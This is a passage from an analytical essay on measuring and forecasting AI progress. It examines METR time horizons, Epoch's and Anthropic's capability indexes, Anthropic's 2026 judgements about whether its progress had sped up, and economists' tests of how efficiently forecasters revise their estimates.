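The time-horizon formula shows why the top of that interval is so high. Suppose the estimate depends only on a suite's six hardest tasks, which take about 16 hours each. With β at 1, a model that passes three of them has a horizon of 16 hours, one that passes four has a horizon of 32 hours, and one that passes five has a horizon of 80 hours. A model that passes all six has no finite horizon, because the data don't show where it starts to fail. METR's real estimates also use shorter tasks, but those can't establish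 how far beyond 16 hours a model's ability extends.

The interval for Mythos Preview covers 2.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 17 hours by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The AECI implied 34 to 40 hours. All of these values fall within METR's interval, so a model on trend and one with twice the expected horizon could have received the same estimate, and a real jump would appear on the chart mostly as a longer error bar.

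The 80% horizon was still measurable, at 3 hours 6 minutes. It was 44% below the prediction from the April AECI values and 33% below the prediction from the revised ones, so rescoring removed part of the forecast error without any new result from METR. But this isn't a fair test of the prediction. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR tested a version from February or March, while the AECI values were for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some cybersecurity tests.

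METR could reduce the problem with longer tasks, and the expansion in January probably helped. Under the old suite, the upper end of METR's (2026) interval for Opus 4.5 was eleven times the lower end, compared with six and a half times for Mythos Preview. But a commenter in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that collecting even an incomplete set of human completion times took several researcher-years, and predicts that creating and timing tasks will become exponentially harder as they get longer. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours also depends on outside context, so longer tasks would be less realistic as self-contained tests.

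An index of many benchmarks has a higher ceiling because its maintainers can keep adding harder ones. But perfect scores are still a problem because they imply infinite capability under the ECI formula. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, a perfect score would then imply a capability of 178, compared with 167 if the limit were 99%. The other benchmarks reduce the effect, and Epoch excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Tim H (2026) warned in November, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the choice of limit still matters.

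### First published and latest values

Economists have long had the same problem with official statistics. In January 2009 the US government estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It later revised the fall to more than 8%. Anyone who tests a forecasting method on the revised figures uses information that nobody had at the time.

Economists therefore keep vintages, which are copies of a dataset as it stood on a given date. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the best-known collection for the US economy at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Their real-time dataset shows what a forecaster could have seen in each quarter since 1965. In a table of vintages, each row is a period and each column is a vintage, so reading across a row shows how the estimate for that period changed.

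For AI trends, a fair test would fit the trend model to the vintage available before a model's release, then compare the forecast with both the first published score and the latest one. The first score is closer to the scale on which the forecaster made the forecast. The latest usually rests on more results and fewer mistakes. For example, the faster trend for time horizons, starting from o3, projected about 10 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's first estimate was 45% above that, but the corrected one was only 20% above it. The later value is clearly better here because METR had fixed an error. (Even this comparison mixes vintages, since o3's 1.5 hours came from the old tasks.)

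Whether the original or the revised value is better is harder to judge for the ECI than for GDP. A statistician revising GDP for 2008 is still trying to measure the same quantity. Later data can correct an ECI score, but new benchmarks can also change what the index measures.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much the vintage can matter. Its apparent surprise of about 6 points came from comparing its November score with Epoch's September line, but Epoch had switched the index to a new statistical model on 4 November, five days before the release. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Other scores near the top had also risen since September. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 in mid-September to 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, before the switch,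 and GPT-6 Astra went from 166 in September to 169 in November.

The apparent surprise has two parts:

new score − old forecast = (new score − forecast on the new scale) + (forecast on the new scale − old forecast)

If the whole trend line rose by 2 or 3 points, as those two models did, Fable 5.2 was only 3 or 4 points above it on the new scale. The line may have moved less than that, because Epoch may only have added results for two recent models. Bogaart and colleagues still placed Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend, but the 6-point figure is probably too high.

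People who bet on the index face the same uncertainty. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* settles on Epoch's latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its method. One bracket covers 170 to 175 and the next covers 175 to 180. Fable 5.2 scores 174, so a modest revision could change the winning bracket without any new model.

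METR makes past versions fairly easy to recover. Its website still offers the Time Horizon 1.0 series beside version 1.1, with raw data, public analysis code and a dated list of updates. It doesn't offer a separate series with the values from before the March correction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists dated changes to Epoch's database of AI models. For the ECI, Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the code but mentions no archive of past scores. The tables attached to Epoch's dated articles can serve as partial records of past scores, and they make it possible to compare the May and September scores. Anthropic's system cards are also dated, but readers have to measure dots on a chart to get most of the AECI values.

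## A baseline that moved: Anthropic's capability trend in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and METR drew three different conclusions from the AECI. In April, Anthropic's progress seemed to have sped up. In June, Anthropic saw a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate, and in November, METR found a rate about twice the old one. New models explain part of the difference, but the baseline also changed each time.

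Anthropic watches the trend because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about safeguards for increasingly capable models. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI probably isn't speeding it up. This reasoning could fail if new ideas are getting harder to find, because AI might then be doing only enough to keep progress from slowing. A faster trend doesn't show that AI is responsible, since extra staff, tools or computing power could have the same effect.

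### April: a bend that depends on one model

Anthropic calculates a slope ratio by dividing the trend's slope after a breakpoint by its slope before it. It uses each model's highest-scoring configuration and includes only models that raised the company's own record. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 at Opus 4.5 to 4.28 at Opus 4.6.

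The highest ratio rests on Mythos Preview alone, because no other model comes after that breakpoint. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, the ratio is

slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × Δt)

Here J is the new model's height above the old line, b is the old slope, and Δt is the time since the breakpoint. Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic put J at 5.8 points and b at 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, which gives a ratio of about 3.6. Opus 4.6 may have been slightly off the line, which could explain the difference from 4.28. The ratio depends on the release date as well as the size of the surprise. If a model with the same J had come six months after Opus 4.6, the ratio would have been only 1.9.

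With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, two models come after it, and Opus 4.6 lowers the later slope. Under the same assumptions, the ratio is about 1.9, close to Anthropic's published 1.86. A single 5.8-point jump can therefore explain both ends of the published range fairly well, even if the underlying rate never changed.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available at the time. This was a sensible way to test whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. A new model's score might often start too high, for example because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it, and then fall as more results arrive. If earlier models had produced similar breaks that later disappeared, the one at Mythos Preview would mean little.

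Even a clean result from this check would be modest evidence. Anthropic's trend line before Mythos Preview ran through eight models, and a forecaster needs at least three to estimate both a line and the scatter around it, which leaves at most five earlier releases to compare with Mythos Preview. If the trend hadn't changed, the newest of the six surprises would still be the largest about one time in six. The check also can't show whether a break in the trend will last.

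Anthropic described the walk-forward check in the card without giving its results. It summarized the results of other tests, but the summaries are hard to reconcile. It wrote that removing groups of benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, but also that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both could be true if the bend always appeared and only its size changed. Without the individual results, readers can't tell how small the bend became.

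### Opus 4.7 and the frozen line

In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic replaced the slope ratio with a simpler comparison. It fitted a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, kept that baseline fixed, and measured how far later models were from it. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, said the new model was "almost exactly on the line". It took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. On that view, Anthropic had added a larger class of model, and progress within each class continued at the old rate.

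Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence for a steady rate than it seems. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled as soon as Opus 4.6 was out, Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, should have scored 2.6 points above the trend line. It scored 1.0 points above, which is only slightly closer to zero than to 2.6, and the error bars on AECI scores are several points wide. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a record.

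### June: the old trend, shifted up

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, released in June, a record AECI of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that its models were still improving along the trend it had observed since Claude 3 Opus, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump".

Anthropic used two baselines in the same card. The chart shows the line fitted before Mythos Preview, and both Mythos models are well above it. But the conclusion says Mythos 5 remains on "the established capability-over-time trend", which is true only of the line after Anthropic moved it up. METR tested a pre-release version on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also called the model "roughly on-trend", although those tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities.

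Anthropic judged Mythos 5's result "inconsistent with" compounding acceleration, in which each model speeds up work on the next. It argued that if such acceleration had begun with Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. Instead, Mythos 5 was above the line by a similar amount.

The expectation of a widening gap is correct in the long run, but a doubled rate would have widened it by only 2.3 points in the nine weeks between the two releases. Any compounding from the use of Mythos Preview also had little time to take effect, because Anthropic's staff first had general access to an early version on 24 February, 15 weeks before Mythos 5 came out. In April, Anthropic had said that a trend up to Mythos Preview couldn't reflect what that model would contribute to later ones.

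The claim that the gap didn't widen holds for the central estimates. Mythos 5 scored 2.38 points more than Mythos Preview, and the old slope predicts a gain of 2.35 over nine weeks. But the 95% intervals are wide, at 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview. Their implications for the rate of progress depend on how far the two scores share the same errors. The table shows the chance that a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would have detected a doubled rate, for three possible degrees of shared error.

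| Correlation between the two models' errors | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for the rate, points a year | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | −17 to 44 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | −8 to 35 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 to 24 | 83% |

Only the last row excludes a doubled rate, which would be 27 points a year. Some correlation is likely, since both scores come from the same fit and share many benchmarks. A correlation as high as 0.9 would be surprising, because different models have different strengths.

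The published intervals may also understate the real errors, because they come from refits that each keep 80% of the benchmarks. A simple average of independent benchmarks would vary only half as much across such subsets as across entirely new sets of benchmarks. The AECI isn't a simple average, but the same problem probably affects it to some extent.

Based on the first two rows of the table, the two releases therefore favoured the old rate over a doubled one by odds of only about 1.5 or 2 to 1. That is a reason to lean towards a jump, but not enough to call a doubled rate inconsistent with the data.

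### An acceleration that started before the baseline ended

Another possibility is that progress sped up before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's frozen line included Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026). If the speedup had begun by then, those models raised the baseline and would make later models look less surprising than they were.

If the rate doubled in mid-October 2025 and the eight models in the baseline were spaced evenly from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, the true earlier rate would have to be about 12.3 points a year to match Anthropic's fitted slope of 13.6. The table compares the resulting gaps above Anthropic's frozen line with those a single jump would produce.

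| | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in April, old rate afterwards | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Doubled rate since October 2025 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Measured gap | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The measured gap for Mythos 5 assumes that the June rescoring didn't change Mythos Preview's distance from the line. The jump fits both models' scores perfectly, but its size was chosen to match Mythos Preview, so only Mythos 5's score tests it. The doubled rate misses Mythos Preview's score by 1.9 points, or roughly one standard error.

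In this example, a trend line fitted only to models from before October would have put Mythos Preview 5.9 points above the trend. Including the two later models in the baseline reduced that gap by 2 points. Anthropic had frozen its baseline before the surprising model arrived, as a forecaster should, but that helps only if the baseline ends before the trend starts to change.

### August: just under two

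The question of a doubling came up again in Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the public version, where the company said Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into production. Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

The risk report compared research with AI to research without it at the same point in time, while the slope ratio compares current progress with past progress. If Anthropic had also hired many more researchers, the slope ratio could be higher than AI's contribution alone would explain.

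The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the likely error in any such estimate, so it is weak evidence about whether a threshold has been crossed.

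In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had made the related objection that Anthropic's argument focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do so.

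### METR's November assessment

METR's fuller assessment followed on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

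If the old rate was about 13 points a year, the rate since October 2025 has been roughly 25. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Even for this one estimate, sources described the baseline differently. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, compared the new rate with the rate a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared it with the previous twelve months. The two baselines would be nearly the same if progress was steady from March 2024 to October 2025, but would differ if the rate changed within that period.

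METR's ratio of 1.9 is hard to explain by a single jump. A jump of 5.8 points in April 2026, with the old rate before and after it, would give a ratio between 1.4 and 1.6 for the year from October 2025, depending on how one fits the later slope. The top of that range only just reaches the lower end of METR's interval.

The extra evidence came largely from models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. He says the estimate was about 1.7 in Anthropic's card for a Haiku model and rose to 1.9 because more recent internal models were added.

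Including internal models can show an acceleration earlier, but it makes dates harder to compare. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced the model. If a chart dated new models by first internal use and old ones by public release, the new models would look up to 1.6 points further ahead, assuming the old rate of progress. A fair slope ratio requires the same dating rule before and after the breakpoint.

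Recent progress on the public ECI has been uneven. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it scored 164 that month. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Progress between the first two models was about 7 points a year, so a forecaster in September could reasonably have concluded that the June reading was correct, or even that progress had slowed. From June to November, the rate was between 20 and 27 points a year. The lower figure allows for a rise of 2 or 3 points from rescoring.

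METR's estimate also depends on the analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of models matters especially, since the ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, which could make comparisons with their models misleading. Saturated benchmarks are another problem. Anthropic had noted in April that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, and METR reported in November that saturation was increasing.

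Outsiders can't resolve these uncertainties because they haven't seen most of the relevant evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate more closely than any other part of the case, though it isn't the part METR relied on most.

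### Did the June reading delay recognition?

There is a fairly straightforward case that Anthropic's baseline moved. METR dates the speedup in Anthropic's progress to October 2025, yet in June the company described its progress as roughly constant and treated Mythos 5 as evidence against a recent change in slope. Mythos 5 was not surprising by then because Anthropic had already moved the trend up by the size of the first surprise.

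The figure METR published in November, 1.86, had already appeared in April as Anthropic's slope ratio with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, a few weeks after METR's breakpoint. Adding Mythos 5 to that calculation would have been an obvious next step. Anthropic wrote in June that it had included the model in the slope-ratio analysis, but it didn't state a new ratio alongside its conclusion.

But the agreement between 1.86 and 1.9 is partly luck. The April figure depended on two models after the breakpoint, and a single jump would have produced almost the same number. Anthropic's range also extended to 4.3, which was much too high for the following months, and anyone who picks out 1.86 now is choosing the breakpoint after seeing the answer.

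The June data couldn't have settled the matter. With the measurement errors in the first two rows of the earlier table, a doubling that began in April would have taken four to six months to detect with 80% probability, which means until some time between August and October. Anthropic's August estimate was already close to two, although it came from other evidence, and METR finished its work at the end of October. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anthropic was therefore revising its view about as fast as the data allowed.

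Anthropic also kept the old line on its June chart, so readers could see that both Mythos models were above it. It based its conclusion on the judgment of its staff as well as the AECI. They had used Mythos 5 extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing senior researchers. The question in June was whether gains were compounding, which is a stronger claim than a change to a faster steady rate.

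I think the level-shift reading delayed recognition by a few months at most. A jump was a reasonable best guess in June, but Anthropic expressed it with too much confidence. It would have been more accurate to say that the gap hadn't visibly widened and a doubled rate was still possible. That would have given readers a reason to keep comparing new scores with the old trend line, since the two explanations implied scores almost 7 points apart by December.

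### Why progress sped up

An estimate of the rate doesn't show what caused it. In April Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the company's progress. It credited human research for the gains it could identify. It also noted that any help from AI had come from models before Mythos Preview, so the bend wasn't evidence of what the new model could do. Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries turned out to be overstated when Anthropic investigated them.

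The remaining reason concerned a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this wouldn't double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

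Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, arrives at a much lower requirement. Progress in capabilities comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its usual path, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the current requirement to about ten times.

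The disagreement matters because Anthropic's staff now informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. If overall progress rises with productivity raised to a fixed power, a twelvefold gain speeds progress up by a factor of 1.6 when doubling it takes a fortyfold gain, and by 2.1 when doubling it takes a tenfold gain. Both results fall inside METR's interval, so the AECI can't show which view of research is right. Staff may also be overestimating their own productivity.

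METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had influenced the early part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. This largely rules out compute growth as an explanation for the overall trend, although it doesn't show how much compute went into any single model. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

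The cause of the faster progress affects whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. As Cotra describes the July version of the policy, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the reason. The comparison is with a fixed past period, so a trend line that moves up after each jump would be the wrong baseline. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

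METR's central figures make this a close call. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would fall short of two if the policy counts only AI's share. If the policy counts the total and requires only that AI is a plausible main cause, 1.9 is close enough to two that the answer depends on measurement error.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public ECI roughly doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, then stayed fairly constant. Anthropic's rate didn't jump in 2024 but made a similar jump in late 2025. The same change in training methods might therefore explain both jumps, with Anthropic's coming a year after OpenAI's. Few people credited AI assistance with the 2024 acceleration, because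 the AI agents of the time weren't good enough to contribute much.

This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it could help explain why including all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause, but the evidence for that judgement is mostly redacted. The similarity between the two breaks is only suggestive, since two different causes could each double a rate.

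The explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, its progress should continue at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate should keep rising. An increase from twice to three times the old rate would add about another 13 points a year, and detecting it would again take four to six months with the AECI's present errors.

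## What past forecast revisions show

Anthropic's June reading was one judgement about one company. Other forecasters have predicted the same outcome several times, revising their estimates as new AI models came out, or have predicted benchmark scores that are now known. If forecasters tend to react too slowly to surprises, these records should show it, and economists have a test for that tendency.

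### How to test a run of revisions

William Nordhaus set out the test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). It needs several forecasts of one fixed quantity, such as the highest ECI score on 31 December, made on different dates. If a forecaster uses all the available evidence each time, only news can change the forecast. News is unpredictable, so an upward revision this quarter shouldn't make another one more likely next quarter. In the regression

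revision = a + ρ × previous revision + error

an efficient forecaster therefore has a ρ of zero. A positive ρ means that revisions come in runs, usually because the forecaster takes in the evidence a little at a time. Nordhaus found such runs in the forecasts he examined.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with what happened afterwards:

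outcome − latest forecast = a + β × latest revision + error

β is positive when forecasters revise too little and negative when they revise too far. For professional forecasts of US inflation, β was about 1.2, so when forecasters raised their average forecast by 1 point, inflation typically came in another 1.2 points above the new forecast. If forecasters close a share G of the gap between their old forecast and the one the evidence supports, β equals (1 − G)/G, so a β of 1.2 implies they closed about 45% of the gap.

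Suppose new evidence justifies raising a forecast from 150 to 160 immediately, but the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each quarter. The next three forecasts are 155, 157.5 and 158.75. Each revision is half the size of the one before, so ρ is 0.5. After the first revision of 5 points, the outcome is still 5 points above the forecast, so β is 1.

The inflation result concerns the average of many people's forecasts. That average can move slowly even if everyone responds sensibly to what they know, because they don't all know the same things. Later research often found that individual economic forecasters overreacted to new information.

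The two regressions can disagree when trend lines are refitted. In the earlier example, eight evenly spaced models lie on a straight line, and then scores either make a lasting jump of 5.8 points or start rising by 3 points per model instead of 2. After each new model, the forecaster refits the line and predicts the score of the twentieth model. The table shows how far each prediction is above the old line.

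| Newest model in the fit | Forecast after a lasting jump | Revision | Forecast after faster growth | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 6.4 | +6.4 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| 10th | 9.3 | +2.9 | 2.5 | +1.4 |
| 11th | 10.4 | +1.1 | 3.9 | +1.4 |
| 12th | 10.7 | +0.3 | 5.1 | +1.2 |
| Actual result | 5.8 | | 12.0 | |

Both forecasts go up four times in a row. In the case with faster growth, the forecaster reacts too little, and the forecast is still 7 points too low after four models. In the case with the jump, the forecast is slightly too high after the first revision, and the next three raise it further. A run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that the forecaster could have done better, but we need the outcome to tell whether the revisions were too small or too large.

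### METR's doubling times

Since March 2025, METR has published estimates of how fast time horizons double. The table separates the long-run estimates from those based on recent models.

| Estimate | Since 2019, days | Since 2023, days | Shorter windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 212 | 191 | 104 days (2024 models) |
| Revised paper, with o3 added | 207 | about 170 | 143 days (2024 models) |
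| Two-line comparison, November 2025 | | | about 4 months (recent models) |
| Time Horizon 1.0, before the January 2026 change | 196 | 165 | |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 196 | 131 | about 3 months (2025 models) |
| Results to April 2026 | 188 | 129 | |

The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the long-run doubling time. It describes growth since 2023 as about 20% faster than the long-run rate, which implies a doubling time of about 170 days. The April figures are from METR's results file, as reported in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

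The long-run doubling time has never risen, and part of its fall was predictable. By January 2026, it was clear that models since 2023 had improved faster than the long-run trend line. If new models kept improving at the faster rate, adding them to the fit would shorten the long-run doubling time. By April, it had fallen by another eight days. The long-run figure can still be correct as a description of the average since 2019, but it fails Nordhaus's test as a forecast because its next revision was predictable from data that METR had already published.

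Kwa and colleagues used the long-run trend to forecast when AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was late 2029 in an earlier version of the paper and mid-2029 in the revised one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which leaves 3.8 doublings. These would take until early 2028 at 188 days per doubling, or until mid-2027 at 129 days. Updating the forecast with these figures would therefore move the date earlier again, by more than a year.

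METR's public wording changed gradually too. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that AI capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster" than the long-term trend. By November, METR was showing the faster trend as a second line. Caution was reasonable, because the shortest windows were unstable. The doubling time for 2024 models went from 104 days in the original paper to 143 in the revised one, although both estimates covered the same year.

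The 2024 rate may have been so fast because models were crossing the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons rise easily. OpenAI's o1 ended that year just above that range, at 39 minutes. If this explanation is right, growth should have slowed in 2025, provided that underlying ability kept improving at the same pace. The later estimates show little sign of a slowdown.

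Some of the revisions came from METR's measurements rather than from new models. Of the 62-day fall in the doubling time since 2023, 34 days came when METR changed its task suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The 32% fall since 2023 is well outside that range, but the 11% fall in the long-run estimate is only just outside it. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the doubling time.

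The direction of METR's future corrections is harder to predict. In March, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its model would lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models. Noise in the task lengths alone might account for a reduction of about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. But ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

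### A forecast that quadrupled in seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 comes closer to what Nordhaus's test requires because its target date was fixed. On 14 January, Cotra predicted what the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. On 5 March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours.

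That revision was larger than the surprise. Going from Opus 4.5's roughly 5 hours in November to 24 hours by the end of 2026 would take a doubling every 5.8 months. On that path, the best model in early February would have had a horizon of 6.7 hours, but Opus 4.6 had 12. If Cotra had treated the difference as a lasting jump and kept the old rate, the new forecast would have been 43 hours. Reaching 100 hours also requires faster growth after the jump, with the horizon doubling every 3.5 months from February onwards.

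Cotra had reasons for the change beyond one model's score, which would be weak evidence on its own, especially with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months.

The January forecast already included an upward adjustment for recent progress, and the next result suggested that the adjustment was too small. This fits a positive β, but it is only one case. The March forecast will be hard to score because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra expected that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough for the models of late 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant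 to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027, with superhuman AI following soon after. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, had been 2027. He moved it to 2028 shortly before publication, after the releases of xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

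AI 2027 was mostly finished before METR published its trend, but its authors had considered both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. When o3 came out above METR's line in spring 2025, Kokotajlo said that if the acceleration was real, it would be clear by that summer and his timelines would shorten.

Progress sped up in 2025, to perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate by Redwood Research's estimate. Yet Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened, and by November he put the date at around 2030. Progress was faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. According to one reader's calculation, the scenario's accelerating curve implied an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August, compared with 20 for the previous best models.

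A forecasting model published in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than its authors' previous model had. The date moved mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, which was a change in their assumptions more than a reaction to new scores.

In early 2026 the revisions reversed direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland made a similar change. The changes were due partly to newer models' results and partly to METR's new task suite. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By November, Mowshowitz judged that the roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

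These revisions went in both directions. Kokotajlo's AGI date moved later twice during 2025, and his coding date then moved earlier. This is only weak evidence that he overreacted in 2025, because the two dates refer to different milestones and a change of one or two years is small compared with his stated uncertainty.

The two moves to later dates are also weaker evidence of bias than they look, because forecasters can postpone a date only while the event hasn't happened. If the chance of AGI is the same every year and the median is three years away, the median will still be three years away after a year without AGI. An efficient forecaster would therefore move the median date one year later. In expectation, this delay is balanced by the 21% chance that AGI would have arrived during that year. Kokotajlo thought AGI in 2025 was much less likely than that, so this explains only part of his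 change.

### Benchmark forecasts with known results

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score because the dates and the tests are fixed. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MMLU, on which Chinchilla beat the forecasts in 2022. Another was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%.

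| Forecast made in 2021 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

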